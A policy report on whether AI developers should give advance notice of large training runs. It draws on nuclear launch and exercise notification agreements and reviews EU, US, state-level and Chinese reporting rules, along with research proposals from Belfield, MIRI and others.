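Notice is possible even when the activity is privately owned. The Hague Code also calls for notice of space rocket launches, many of which private companies now carry out, and governments can pass on those plans because they license the launches. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023), a study of how states have checked compliance with nuclear agreements, lists the need to restrict both corporate and government activity as one similarity between the nuclear and AI cases.

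Commercial runs may look less threatening than military ones, because a company with paying customers has an obvious reason to train a bigger model. But an army could later use the same model, so a truthful statement that a run is commercial would not fully reassure a rival.

### What the sender gives up

Announcing a missile launch reveals fairly little, because foreign satellites would detect it anyway. Advance notice still carries some risk for the launching country. China, for example, worried that the United States would use it to move sensors into position. A data center is also hard to hide, but satellite images can't show whether its chips are training one enormous model, training fifty small ones or answering customers' questions. Rivals could therefore learn something from notice of a training run that they would not otherwise have known.

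Shoker and colleagues acknowledge that states are often reluctant to join security agreements that expose their capabilities. They think this problem can be partly avoided for AI because research that makes models safer is largely separate from research that makes them perform better, so rivals can share the safety work and keep the rest to themselves. This doesn't help much with advance notice of training runs. The planned date and size of a run are facts about performance, and a notice that left them out would contain almost no information.

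Baker is more optimistic that secrecy can be overcome, because rivals have sometimes revealed very sensitive facts. Nearly all states agreed to disclose where their nuclear energy facilities are, and the United States and the Soviet Union even told each other the locations of their nuclear weapon bases. But the two superpowers did so under treaties that also limited the other side's weapons. A state that only exchanged notices of training runs would learn about its rival's plans but would get no limit on them.

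### The 1989 agreement on exercises

A training run resembles a military exercise more than it resembles a single missile launch, because the danger in both lies in what they may lead to. An exercise can alarm a rival because it looks like preparation for war. Bombers take off, submarines leave port and commanders practise sending launch orders, as they might before a real strike.

The American and Soviet foreign ministers signed the *Agreement on Reciprocal Advance Notification of Major Strategic Exercises* (text from the U.S. Department of Defense) at Jackson Hole, Wyoming, on 23 September 1989. Each calendar year, each side must give the other at least 14 days' notice of the start of one major strategic forces exercise that includes heavy bombers. Since 1990, these notices have gone through the same Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers as launch notices. The agreement has no end date, and either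 side can leave with 12 months' written notice.

The text on exercises requires even less detail than the launch agreement. The sender does not have to give the exercise's location, size, length or purpose, or report when it ends. The text also has no rule for a postponed exercise, whereas a launch notice stays valid for four days.

Some of these terms would suit training runs quite well. Two weeks' notice is more natural than 24 hours' for something that takes months to prepare, and announcing only the start of a run would keep most details private. European countries, the United States and Canada had made a similar agreement in 1975 to give 21 days' notice of large military manoeuvres in Europe. If a manoeuvre was arranged less than 21 days ahead, they would give notice as early as possible before it started.

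The limit of one exercise a year is much less suitable because it lets each side choose which exercise to announce. Russia's exercises in 2022 show how hard this makes it to judge compliance. On 17 October an American military official said Washington had received no notice of Russia's expected autumn exercise (Stewart and Ali, 2022, *Moscow still has not notified U.S. about expected nuclear drills*). The notice had arrived by 25 October, according to Euronews (2022), and Washington welcomed it as lowering the risk of miscalculation. The exercise began the next day, so Moscow gave at most nine days' notice.

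Russia appears to have breached the 14-day rule, but it may not have, because the rule requires notice of only one exercise a year. Arms Control Association's *NATO, Russia Conduct Simultaneous Nuclear Exercises* records an earlier Russian exercise in February 2022, which Moscow could have chosen as the one to announce. American officials referred to the duty to announce missile launches, which they traced to New START. If a similar rule required each AI developer to announce only one run a year, most would presumably pick the least sensitive.

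The February 2022 exercise also took place less than a week before Russia invaded Ukraine. Other states can't tell from a notice whether an exercise has a further purpose. Similarly, a developer could announce a training run truthfully and then use the model for a purpose not listed in the notice.

Russia held another large exercise in May 2026, with nearly 65,000 troops, more than 200 missile launchers and 13 submarines. The Defence Ministry first announced it publicly on the day it began, according to Defense News' *Russia launches unannounced nuclear exercise, including Belarusian launch sites* (2026). Russia may still have told the United States privately beforehand, since the 1989 agreement requires only a message between the two centers. Other countries would have had no such warning, which is one reason to pool reports on training runs in an agency with many members.

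START I is a less obvious precedent. Its notification rules, as published by the Federation of American Scientists, required each side to forecast how many strategic weapons it would have at the end of the year. If a side later expected to have more of any type than it had forecast, it had to say so at least 30 days before the change. A developer's plan for a training run is also a forecast, and the planned size may grow. But START I inspectors could compare the forecasts with actual weapons, and notice of a training run would come with no such check unless states agreed on one.

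### What researchers on confidence-building have proposed

A confidence-building measure is a step rivals take to reduce mistaken fears of each other without limiting what either may own or do. Launch notices are a standard example. OpenAI and a research lab at the University of California, Berkeley, hosted a workshop to consider which such measures would suit large AI models. Shoker and colleagues, who included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Hugging Face, wrote the proceedings.

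The workshop's list has six entries:

- crisis hotlines
- sharing of incidents
- published documents on what a model can do and how it was tested
- marks that identify AI-made content
- joint testing and crisis simulations
- sharing of test data and evaluations

The participants' list does not include notice of training runs. They clearly knew the older practice, since the proceedings mention exchanges of data on troop movements and invitations to observe exercises. They also describe the list as incomplete, so the omission isn't a rejection. Still, nearly everything on it concerns existing models or past incidents, which fits their view that a model's capabilities often become clear only after training.

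The idea in the proceedings closest to advance notification is for states to publish who must approve the development of worrying capabilities, or which capabilities need extra approval. That would reveal how a state makes decisions without revealing any particular run. It would also give a rival less warning than advance notice of a run would.

Shoker and colleagues see flexibility as the main advantage of such measures. States can begin with something small and voluntary, change it as the technology changes, and turn it into formal rules later. They also acknowledge that an agreed channel is of little use when one side sees no advantage in using it. In February 2023, for example, the Chinese military refused a hotline call from the American defense secretary after a Chinese balloon crossed the United States.

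Baker draws his lessons from inspections and other ways of checking compliance, which go well beyond notices. States that have given up nuclear weapons declare how much nuclear material they hold and where, and international inspectors check these declarations. The early system concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly missed secret ones. Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons despite inspections, and governments then greatly strengthened the system. An agency that only collected notices of training runs would likewise miss secret runs, and it would not inspect even the declared ones.

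The same history gives some support to starting with notices anyway. Baker finds that all the strongest nuclear systems grew out of weaker ones, and he recommends that states build an incomplete system for AI, with gaps they could close quickly once they had the political will. Notices could be part of that system, but they might not lead to anything stronger, just as the 1988 launch agreement never grew into the planned joint centre.

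### Objections to nuclear comparisons

Two groups at the OpenAI-Berkeley workshop independently called the popular idea of an "IAEA for AI" a potentially problematic analogy. The proceedings give no reasons at that point, but other passages suggest two. First, AI is a general-purpose technology with many civilian uses, so rules written for weapons do not fit it. Second, software spreads easily, and controls on hardware probably won't be enough to prevent misuse, given better algorithms, cheap access to existing models and freely available alternatives.

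The first objection is weaker than it sounds, because nuclear material also has civilian uses. Baker lists tracking such dual-use items across a whole country as one of the difficulties the two fields share. The second objection is serious for any attempt to control how people use AI, but it matters less for a notice, which concerns only the large computation that produces the model. Baker similarly limits his comparison to training on industrial numbers of specialised chips. A notice rule would still miss a dangerous model that somebody made with little computation by modifying an existing one.

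Baker acknowledged a political difference in 2023. He thought states would be less willing to accept costly checks on AI than on nuclear weapons because they gave AI security a fairly low priority, though he expected this might change as the risks became more pressing. A notice, however, costs much less than an inspection.

Nuclear diplomacy with China is also a discouraging model. In November 2026 the American, Chinese and Russian leaders agreed to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set no date for it (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*). A country with fewer advanced chips could borrow China's argument that openness harms the weaker side more, since notices of training runs would show how far behind it was. That country might also gain more from the notices, because the country with more chips would have more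 large runs to announce.

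## What must already be reported before training starts?

The European Union's AI Act has a rule in force that can require a report before training starts. A company must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks of knowing that a model will pass 10²⁵ FLOP. Companies often know this while they are still planning the run, so the deadline can fall before training starts. But the Act doesn't require notice a minimum number of days before training, and a company that makes its estimate late may notify after the run has begun.

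The US Commerce Department proposed a rule in 2024 requiring companies to report their training plans for the next six months. It had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the executive order that called for it in January 2025. The main rules in California, New York and China apply around a model's release or after an incident.

| Rule | Who files | Trigger | When the report is due | Status |
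|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 52 | Developers that offer models in the EU | More than 10²⁵ FLOP in total | Within two weeks of passing the threshold or of knowing that the model will | In force since August 2025, with fines since August 2026 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | Companies developing or intending to develop powerful models | Model could threaten national security | "Ongoing", including planned training | Revoked January 2025 |
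| US quarterly reports, September 2024 | US developers and owners of large clusters | More than 10²⁶ operations, or a very large cluster | Every quarter, covering the next six months | Proposal only |
| US cloud-provider rule, January 2024 | US compute providers | Foreign customer trains a large model | Tied to the deal with the customer | Proposal only |
| California SB 53 | Large developers | More than 10²⁶ operations | By release, or after an incident | In force since January 2026 |
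| New York RAISE Act | Large developers | More than 10²⁶ operations | By release, or after an incident | Takes effect January 2027 |
| China's generative AI measures | Companies offering AI services | Public service that could sway opinion | Around release | In force since August 2023 |

Belfield notes that sixteen companies also made a voluntary commitment at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul to assess risks "before and during training". This commitment does not require them to report each run to a government.

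### The EU's two-week rule

Article 52 concerns models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale risks that come with the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model is in this class if its training takes more than 10²⁵ FLOP. This threshold is fairly low today, since Grok 4's training used about 50 times as much.

The legal text on the European Commission's *Article 52* page requires the developer to give notice without delay, and at most two weeks after the model meets the condition or "it becomes known that it will be met". The second starting point can require notice before the model meets the condition.

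The reason, according to the Act's recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before its articles), is that companies plan such training and set aside chips for it in advance.

In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission advises developers to estimate the total computation before the main training run starts, because they plan the run beforehand. If the estimate is above 10²⁵ FLOP, they should notify the Commission within two weeks. If it is below, they should track their computation throughout training and afterwards, and notify the Commission if the total passes the threshold or seems likely to.

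The start of training therefore does not set the deadline. The table shows what this means for the earlier example, a 72-day run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

| What starts the two weeks | Latest date for the notice |
|---|---|
| Developer estimates the total 30 days before training | 16 days before the start |
| Developer estimates the total 3 days before training | 11 days after the start |
| Run passes 10²⁵ FLOP, about 35 hours in | About 15 days after the start |

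Even under the last interpretation, the Commission would hear about the run with about eight weeks of training left. Smaller runs leave much less time for notice. For the three-day run the size of GPT-4's, an estimate made the day before training began could lead to a notice ten days after training ended.

A developer would struggle to defend putting off the calculation, because it must have had a rough idea of the total when it reserved the chips, and the Act requires notice "without delay". But to prove a breach, the Commission would have to show when the developer knew, probably from internal emails or planning documents.

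The Commission's guidelines leave some doubt about how early it expects notice. The Commission writes that a notice may be necessary "before training is complete", which is a weaker demand than notice before training starts. But it also thinks the duty arises once a developer can foresee that the model is "reasonably likely" to pass the threshold, whereas the Act refers to knowing that it will. The guidelines do not bind companies, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on the guidelines.

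One passage suggests that a plan to train a model can be enough to require notice. The rule took effect on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission expected notices by 16 August from developers that had already trained a model with systemic risk for later release in the EU, were training one, or only planned to. The Commission's *General FAQ* describes the duty more loosely, saying developers must notify "when developing" such a model.

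### What the EU notice contains

The guidelines specifically call for the estimated computation in FLOP, to two significant figures, and an explanation of how the developer arrived at that estimate. They do not list the start date, the end date or the location of the chips.

A Commission official who received only the required facts would know that a very large model was coming, but not when. A missile-launch notice is almost the reverse, giving a date and a place but little information about the missile. Testers who wanted to be ready for the last day of training would have to ask for the date. They might well get an answer, because the AI Office, which supervises these models for the Commission, encourages informal contact with developers during training.

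The size is also less exact than two significant figures suggest, because developers may use any estimation method they believe gives a result accurate to within 30%. The Commission allows this margin partly because developers may have to make the estimate before they finish training. A reported total of 5.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP could mean anything from 3.5 to 6.5 × 10²⁶. Near the threshold, the margin can affect whether a developer has to notify. A developer that expects to use 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP could end up using 1.17 × 10²⁵, and would then have to notify during the run.

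Besides the main run, the total should include computation for later fine-tuning and for generating training data that isn't publicly accessible. If a developer generates 100 examples and trains on the best ten, it has to count the computation used to generate all 100. It can leave out safety tests, failed experiments, and the training of a larger "parent" model whose outputs it uses to train a smaller one, a technique called distillation. The smaller model may then stay below the threshold even though a great deal of computation went into the parent. However, a parent offered in the EU would have to meet the rule itself.

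### Which runs the EU would not hear about

The Commission treats a model as the same model from the start of the main training run to its use by customers, and any further training by the same developer does not create a new one. The developer therefore seems to have to submit only one notice per model. If a developer reported a model at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and then used ten times as much compute to improve it, it would have to keep its risk assessment up to date, but Article 52 does not clearly require a second notice.

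The rule also applies only to companies that offer a model in the EU, wherever they are based, though the Commission extends it to those that plan to. A developer that trains a model for its own research, or for customers elsewhere, seems not to have to give notice. The Act also excludes models built solely for military purposes, so a government would learn nothing from Article 52 about a rival's secret military run, even if every developer complied.

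Belfield overstates the Act's rules on technical documentation by counting them among existing duties to share information before training. The guidelines require the documents for each model that a company places on the market. The company must give them to the AI Office when asked, but the office has no reason to ask about a run it doesn't yet know of.

### What follows from a notice

The EU notice has consequences that a launch notice lacks, though it is not a licence. The provider of a model in the systemic-risk class must test it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft, whereas Russia takes on no new duties by announcing a missile test.

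The developer can argue in its notice that the model is an exception, but it must supply evidence. The Commission wants test results, or forecasts of them if the model isn't finished, and strongly advises developers to describe the model's design and training data as well. A promise to add safeguards doesn't count, because the Commission regards safeguards as a way to manage the risk, not as proof that it is absent. The developer's duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. A developer that wants an exemption before training would have to reveal far more about its plans than one that accepts the classification.

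If a developer fails to notify, the Commission itself can place the model in the class and fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### Has the EU used its powers?

The duty to notify began a year before the Commission could enforce it. The Commission's powers to demand information, test models and impose fines started on 2 August 2026. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the AI Office deals with general-purpose models directly, while national authorities handle most other AI systems.

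The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers in the EU, dates them to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* and writes that providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about their safety duties. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August and describes two groups of requests. One concerned security, outside testing and monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

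These subjects suggest that the Commission's early priorities concerned existing models, not whether developers had announced new ones on time. The Commission has not named the companies that received the safety questions. Developers also file their documents through a confidential platform, according to the European Commission, so outsiders can't easily tell how many notices have arrived or how many came before training, a weakness the Hague Code shares.

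Article 52 requires the Commission to publish an up-to-date list of systemic-risk models while protecting trade secrets. The article does not specify whether a model should be listed before its release. If the Commission listed models as soon as it received a notice, competitors would learn of them while training was still under way.

The Commission has been more outspoken about dangerous models. On 11 September 2026, a journalist asked about incidents involving OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier replied that the Act was "fully enforced" and that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). These measures apply only to models that already exist, so they do not help the Commission find out about a training run. Early notice of a run would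 give it more time to prepare to use them.

### Executive Order 14110 and the 2024 survey

The United States began asking about planned training before the EU did. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023 told the Commerce Department to collect information from companies developing "dual-use foundation models". These are large general models that could seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. The order also covered companies that had shown an intent to develop such a model, so a company could have to report before it had trained anything.

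The companies had to describe "ongoing or planned" training and how they protected it from attack. They also had to report who held the finished model's parameters, how they guarded them, and the results of tests that tried to make the model misbehave. Owners of large computing clusters had to report the sites' location and total computing power. The order required ongoing reports but did not set how many days before a run a company had to report it.

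Commerce did collect some of these plans. On 26 January 2024 it sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models, according to its September proposal in the Federal Register (2024). The survey is a useful precedent because it shows that a government could demand training plans from private companies before a run began. But it was a single survey, and Commerce chose the recipients, so a company it had overlooked would not have received the questions.

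### Quarterly reports on the next six months

In September 2024 Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed making the reports quarterly. Companies would have reported what they had done that quarter and what they planned for the following six months. Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024) gives the threshold for training runs as more than 10²⁶ operations. Clusters would have counted if they had fast enough connections between their chips and could perform at least 10²⁰ operations per second, the combined peak speed of about 100,000 H100s, which is half the number in the example run.

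A calendar deadline works differently from the EU's two-week rule. If a company reports in spring for the quarter that ended on 31 March, its report would cover its plans from April to September. A run due to start in mid-September would therefore be reported five months ahead, much earlier than most proposals for advance notice would require.

But suppose the company decides on 20 April to start a run on 10 May. The decision comes too late for the spring report, and the next quarter doesn't end until 30 June. By then a 72-day run would have been under way for seven weeks. If the company first knew the size of the run on 20 April, the EU rule would have required a notice by 4 May. Very large runs usually take more than three weeks to plan, so this gap might not arise often, but a sudden run might alarm other governments.

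The proposal dealt fairly well with companies that dropped below the reporting threshold. Once a company had filed a report, it would have had to keep reporting each quarter while it met the threshold, then file seven more quarterly reports after dropping below it, confirming that nothing had changed. Those further reports would have given officials a regular occasion to ask about new plans for nearly two years.

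Commerce gave mainly military and industrial reasons for the rule. It wanted to know how many American companies were developing powerful models, so it could judge whether the government should encourage more of them and whether the armed forces could rely on those models. It also wanted to prepare for hostile use of such models. The department promised to keep the reports confidential under the Defense Production Act, the same law it used to demand them. An international agency would have needed separate arrangements to receive this information.

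That same month, Belfield already listed notifying the government before a frontier run among the requirements on AI companies, but the quarterly rule was still only a proposal. *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, marked the rule as unfinished that November. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, which ended the instruction to write the rule. The Defense Production Act was a separate source of authority, so a later administration could probably try again while Congress keeps that law in force.

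### The proposal for cloud companies

The cloud-provider proposal of January 2024 would have required American cloud companies to report any deal with a foreign customer to train a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The report would have disclosed the existence of the training run and the customer's name, address, payment details and internet addresses (Federal Register, 2024). The Commerce Department asked the public what else it should require. It had not yet set the size or other technical conditions that would bring a model under the rule.

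The duty to report arose from the deal, and customers often book chips before they use them, so a report could have arrived before training, but only if the provider knew what the customer intended. Commerce asked which warning signs should lead a provider to presume that a customer was training a large model. A provider would have broken the rule by failing to report a deal it knew or should have known about, and deliberate breaches could have led to criminal penalties.

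The department estimated that between 25 and 1,837 American providers would have to comply. The upper estimate was high because the rule also covered companies that resell computing services. Only a handful of developers train the biggest models, so checking compliance with a rule for providers would take more people than checking a rule for developers, even if only 25 providers were covered.

In *Comment on BIS Request for Comment*, Feldgoise and Dohmen of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology urged Commerce to delay the reporting requirement for AI training until it had persuaded allies to adopt matching rules. They supported the same proposal's checks on customers' identities. Their concern about allies makes sense, since a customer that dislikes reporting can rent chips in another country. It is also an argument for pooling reports internationally, though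 it doesn't settle whether the reports should come before or after training.

The identity checks rested partly on an older executive order, 13984. The training reports came from Order 14110, so they lost their legal basis when Trump revoked it. Together, the two Commerce proposals would have covered American developers at home and foreign developers using American clouds, but not foreign developers using their own chips abroad.

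### California, New York and China

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It imposes most of its duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a general safety framework, and a report on each new model by the time they release it. They normally have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state.

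The law's definition of a developer includes a company that has started training and intends to pass the threshold, but the law does not require the company to announce the run.

An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, would have come closer to requiring advance notice. It would have required developers to write a safety plan before they began training a covered model, publish a redacted version, and send that version to the state's attorney general. The attorney general could have guessed from a new plan that a run was coming, although the plan did not have to give a date. Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

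New York's RAISE Act imposes main duties similar to those in SB 53, but sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting safety incidents. Like SB 53, it focuses on safety documents, releases and incidents, and does not require notice of each planned training run.

China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require a security assessment and a filing with the authorities for public-facing services that could influence opinion or mobilise people. They exempt companies that develop a model without offering it to the public in China. A Chinese company can therefore train a very large model before these measures require any filing. Chinese officials may still learn of the run through state funding, data-center permits or informal contact with the company, but other governments can't count on them to share that information.

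## Who proposes notice before training, and what would it contain?

Belfield makes the most detailed proposal for notice before training, listing eight things a company could tell its government about a planned run. A draft treaty by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that wants to halt the development of AI far more capable than people, would require approval before fairly small runs and ban large ones. The closest idea to a launch notification between governments is a single line in an appendix to that draft.

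### What the companies promised in Seoul

Belfield starts from the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies made voluntarily at the 2024 Seoul summit. The companies promised to assess risks, including "as appropriate, before and during training" (Commitment I), and to be open with the public about how they do so (Commitment VII). They may withhold details that would increase risk or are too commercially sensitive, but they should still share these with "trusted actors", such as their home governments.

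Belfield takes the two commitments together as a reason to tell someone about a run before it starts. Companies promised to assess the risks before training, so they should have something to share by then, but their promise to share information has no date. A company could assess a run in January, train the model until April, disclose the run and the assessment in May, and claim to have kept its word.

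### Belfield's eight items

The table lists what a company could share and sets each item beside the nearest fact in a launch notice.

| What the company would share | What a government could do with it | Nearest fact in a launch notice |
|---|---|---|
| Expected start and end dates | Have testers ready | Planned date or launch window |
| Expected total in FLOP | See whether the run will cross a compute threshold | Class of missile or rocket |
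| Description of the training data | Look for particular dangers | None |
| Expected capability and risk level | Prepare for a more dangerous model | Impact area, loosely |
| Plan for monitoring the model during training | Judge whether the company would notice a surprise | None |
| Location, owner, energy source and power of the cluster | Know whom to ask, and help protect the site | Launch area |
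| Security measures | See where the company needs help against theft | None |
| Who will test the model, with what resources and for how long | Judge whether the testing will be thorough | None |

The 1988 agreement requires three facts about a launch and the Hague Code asks for four, and Belfield's list has a rough counterpart for each. Most of the other items on the list concern how carefully the company is working. Launch notices leave this out entirely, so Russia doesn't have to tell Washington, for example, how well it guards a missile or who has inspected it.

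The description of the data would cover, for example, how much of it is biological sequences such as DNA, because a model trained on many of these might be able to help someone design a dangerous organism. The company could also explain how it guards against data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful examples in the training data.

Expected capability is the hardest item to supply, because a developer can only forecast what its model will be able to do, whereas a navy chooses where its missile will land. Belfield would let companies use their own scales, such as "AI Safety Levels", and state whether they expect the model to approach a risk threshold. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* sets its limits in FLOP, on the grounds that such forecasts are unreliable. A forecast too unreliable to decide whether a run may go ahead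 could still be useful in a notice, where a wrong guess would do much less harm.

Belfield gives a clear answer about who should receive some of the items, but not all. A company would tell the public that its security is good enough and give its government the details, including its security level on a five-step scale from RAND, an American research organisation. He sees little reason to hide the names of outside testers, which companies tend to publish after training anyway. He gives reasons for and against publishing the dates, total computation, data and expected capability, but does not reach a conclusion. These facts matter most in an advance notice, so anyone drafting a rule would have to decide whether to make them public.

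He also sets no deadline, so a company could send everything the evening before training starts. The trusted actors he has in mind are mainly home governments, so an international agency would need a further agreement to see the same information.

Belfield expects the burden to be small, because companies already have all of this information before they commit to such an expensive project. That is convincing for dates and chips, but a company may be more reluctant to put a capability forecast in writing, since others could later hold it to the forecast.

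### Checking the figures against one another

A government that asks for several figures can check whether they are consistent. Belfield suggests comparing the length of the run, the computation, the amount of data and the expected capability. If they don't match, the government has grounds to ask more questions.

If the notice also gives the cluster's computing power, recipients can check the dates against the declared total. In the example run, 200,000 chips working at 40% of their peak speed perform 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 72 days. If the notice gave the same chips and total but a length of 30 days, the chips would have to reach 96% of their peak, when 30–50% is typical. There may be an innocent explanation, since training at 8-bit precision would double the peak and lower the share to a plausible 48%. A stated length of 150 days would be more suspicious, because the chips could perform about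 10²⁷ FLOP in that time, twice the declared total.

The total can also be checked against the data, using the rule of thumb that total FLOP is about six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. If the developer planned to use 40 trillion tokens once each, the size of the model would be:

5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (6 × 4 × 10¹³) ≈ 2.1 × 10¹² parameters

This is about 19 tokens for each parameter, close to the ratio of 20 that DeepMind researchers found in 2022 to be the most efficient use of computation. With only 4 trillion tokens, the same total would imply a model of 21 trillion parameters, or about one token for every five parameters. An official could ask whether the developer had left out most of its data or planned to train on it ten times. Smaller mismatches mean little, because developers often train small models, which are cheaper to run, on far more data than the ratio suggests,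 and because many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token.

Capability is the least precise of the four. Scaling laws, the patterns that relate a model's computation and data to its performance, predict its average error fairly well but are much less reliable for particular skills. Belfield warns that they are not an exact science and that surprises happen during training. Still, a company that announced a run ten times larger than its last and expected no gain in capability would need to explain why.

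Figures that match may still be false. If a developer halved the total compute, the data and the length of the run, the figures would still be consistent. The comparison is more useful when outsiders can check one of the figures themselves, as they often can with the size of the site. A developer that understated its run would then have to explain what the chips were doing the rest of the time, though it could plausibly say they were serving customers.

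### From notice to approval

In his 2024 paper, Belfield treats notice as a first step, to be followed by safety assessments and then approval. The assessments would resemble the safety cases that nuclear power plant operators prepare, and independent assessors could comment on them. For approval, he points to regulators who already approve some high-risk biological experiments in advance.

Even in the first stage, developers would be legally required to send the notice before training, though they would not have to wait for a reply. Governments could refuse advanced chips to companies that did not take part, and Belfield thinks they should halt any run that a developer had failed to announce. The missile agreements have no equivalent, because an unannounced missile would land before anyone could object.

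MIRI's draft begins roughly where Belfield's path ends. It sets these limits:

- Up to 10²² FLOP, anyone may train without telling the agency.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a run needs approval.
- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, training is forbidden.
- Further training of an existing model is forbidden above 10²³ FLOP.

These limits are very low by current standards. The example run is 500 times the ban's threshold, and even GPT-4 would be about 21 times the threshold. The example cluster would pass 10²² FLOP in about two minutes and 10²⁴ in three and a half hours, so a report sent after the start would be almost useless for enforcing the limits. Sixteen H100s, which cost around $500,000 in 2025, could reach 10²² in about a week, so the agency would also receive reports from universities and small firms that Belfield's scheme would not cover.

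Under Article IV, the state where the run takes place must report it to the treaty's technical agency before it begins. The report must include an estimate of the total FLOP, all the training code and all the training data, which the agency's staff may examine under supervision. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must then both approve the run in writing, so either country could block a run anywhere in the coalition. The report doesn't have to include a start date, presumably because the inspectors' approval decides when the run can start.

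Another version of the treaty text has the same limits but counts 30 days without a reply as approval. For a developer whose report caused no concern, this would be much like giving a month's notice, though the agency could extend the period as often as it liked.

MIRI's researchers acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty does not exist. They chose strict limits because they believe that a sufficiently advanced AI could cause human extinction, and that governments must therefore act before anyone trains it. A government that doesn't share this fear could still want advance notice, but would have little reason to accept the rest of the treaty.

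### Proposals for notice between governments

The same researchers sketch a possible path to the treaty. In Stage Two, the United States and China would "pre-notify" each other of major training runs and releases above agreed thresholds. Once a year they would also exchange confidential information about their most consequential systems, including what they are for, what they can do and where the data centers are. This is meant to stop either side from mistaking rapid progress in AI for a sign of imminent aggression, and launch notices have a very similar purpose.

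The line on notices gives no deadline or threshold and doesn't list what a notice would contain. In the next stage, the two countries would begin to negotiate the ban. MIRI's researchers call the whole sequence a hypothetical scenario, not a recommendation.

CHARTS (Collaborative Handling of Artificial intelligence Risks with Training Standards), a 2023 proposal for an agreement between the United States, its allies and China, also focuses on prohibition. Governments would forbid runs likely to produce a powerful AI that acts against its makers' intentions. They would judge the danger by signs such as the size of the run and the training method, and would check compliance through inspections and features built into chips. They would almost certainly need to know about a run beforehand to forbid it, but the published summary contains no separate rule on notice.

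The CHARTS proposal estimates that a signed agreement would take about four years, with a range of two to eight, after political leaders and the public became seriously alarmed. The 1988 launch agreement took only weeks because draft procedures already existed. Someone could likewise draft a short text on training runs before governments need it.

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, has since proposed Plan A. Planned Obsolescence's *total research transparency would be nice* describes the plan as an arms control deal between the United States and China. As *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) summarises it, the countries would reach agreement in 2029, pause the development of the most advanced AI in 2035 and resume in 2040. During the pause, each side would declare its computing power and train models only in clusters open to audit. Notices would add little, since auditors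 would already have access to the clusters. An online critique, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, objects that the plan makes all computing visible to governments but has no procedure for deciding what to do next. This objection applies less to notices alone, because the receiver doesn't have to decide anything.

Most other proposals from 2026 concern emergencies or general openness. *The Closing Window* (2026) recommends that the United States and China tell each other where their major AI data centers are and how capable their unreleased systems are. A government could learn a lot from these updates, but it might not learn that a particular run was about to start. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (Center for American Progress, 2026) lists five aims for talks between the two countries, including an emergency line and a shared definition of a serious threat, but does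 not include notice of training runs.

Karson and Koh, in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, propose a voluntary channel that borrows from the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers. Officials would use it to report events that need an urgent response, such as a dangerous AI malfunction. A planned training run would not qualify, but Karson and Koh also want officials to exchange routine messages to keep the channel working. Notices of training runs would serve well as these messages, much as ordinary arms-control notifications have for the nuclear centers.

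The Carnegie Endowment (2026) doubts that binding agreements with real force are possible now, and prefers that each country reduce the risks in parallel for its own reasons. Brookings' *How the US and China Can Cooperate to Reduce Urgent AI Risks* gives the example of both countries declaring that humans would keep control of nuclear weapons. They negotiated when and how to announce the policy, but neither made its own restraint depend on the other's. Each country could likewise require notice from its own developers. That would help it at home, but its rival would learn nothing until the two agreed to exchange the notices.

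### Two sample notices

No published draft agreement appears to apply the missile rules to training runs. The notices in the table illustrate, with invented details, how a developer might announce the example run. The minimal notice contains about as much information as a launch notice, and the full notice follows Belfield's list.

| Field | Minimal notice | Full notice |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Company A | Company A, with a named contact |
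| Expected start | 1 March 2027 | 1 March 2027 |
| Expected end | Not given | 12 May 2027 |
| Total computation | Between 10²⁶ and 10²⁷ FLOP | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Place | Country only | Named site, owned by Company B and powered by gas |
| Chips | Not given | 200,000 H100s at 40% of peak |
| Data | Not given | 40 trillion tokens of text and code, filtered for planted examples; no biological sequences |
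| Expected capability | Not given | Better at programming than the company's current model; below its threshold for help with biological weapons |
| Monitoring | Not given | Tests every two weeks, with a pause if a threshold is near |
| Security | Not given | RAND level 3 |
| Outside testers | Not given | Two groups, with six weeks after training |

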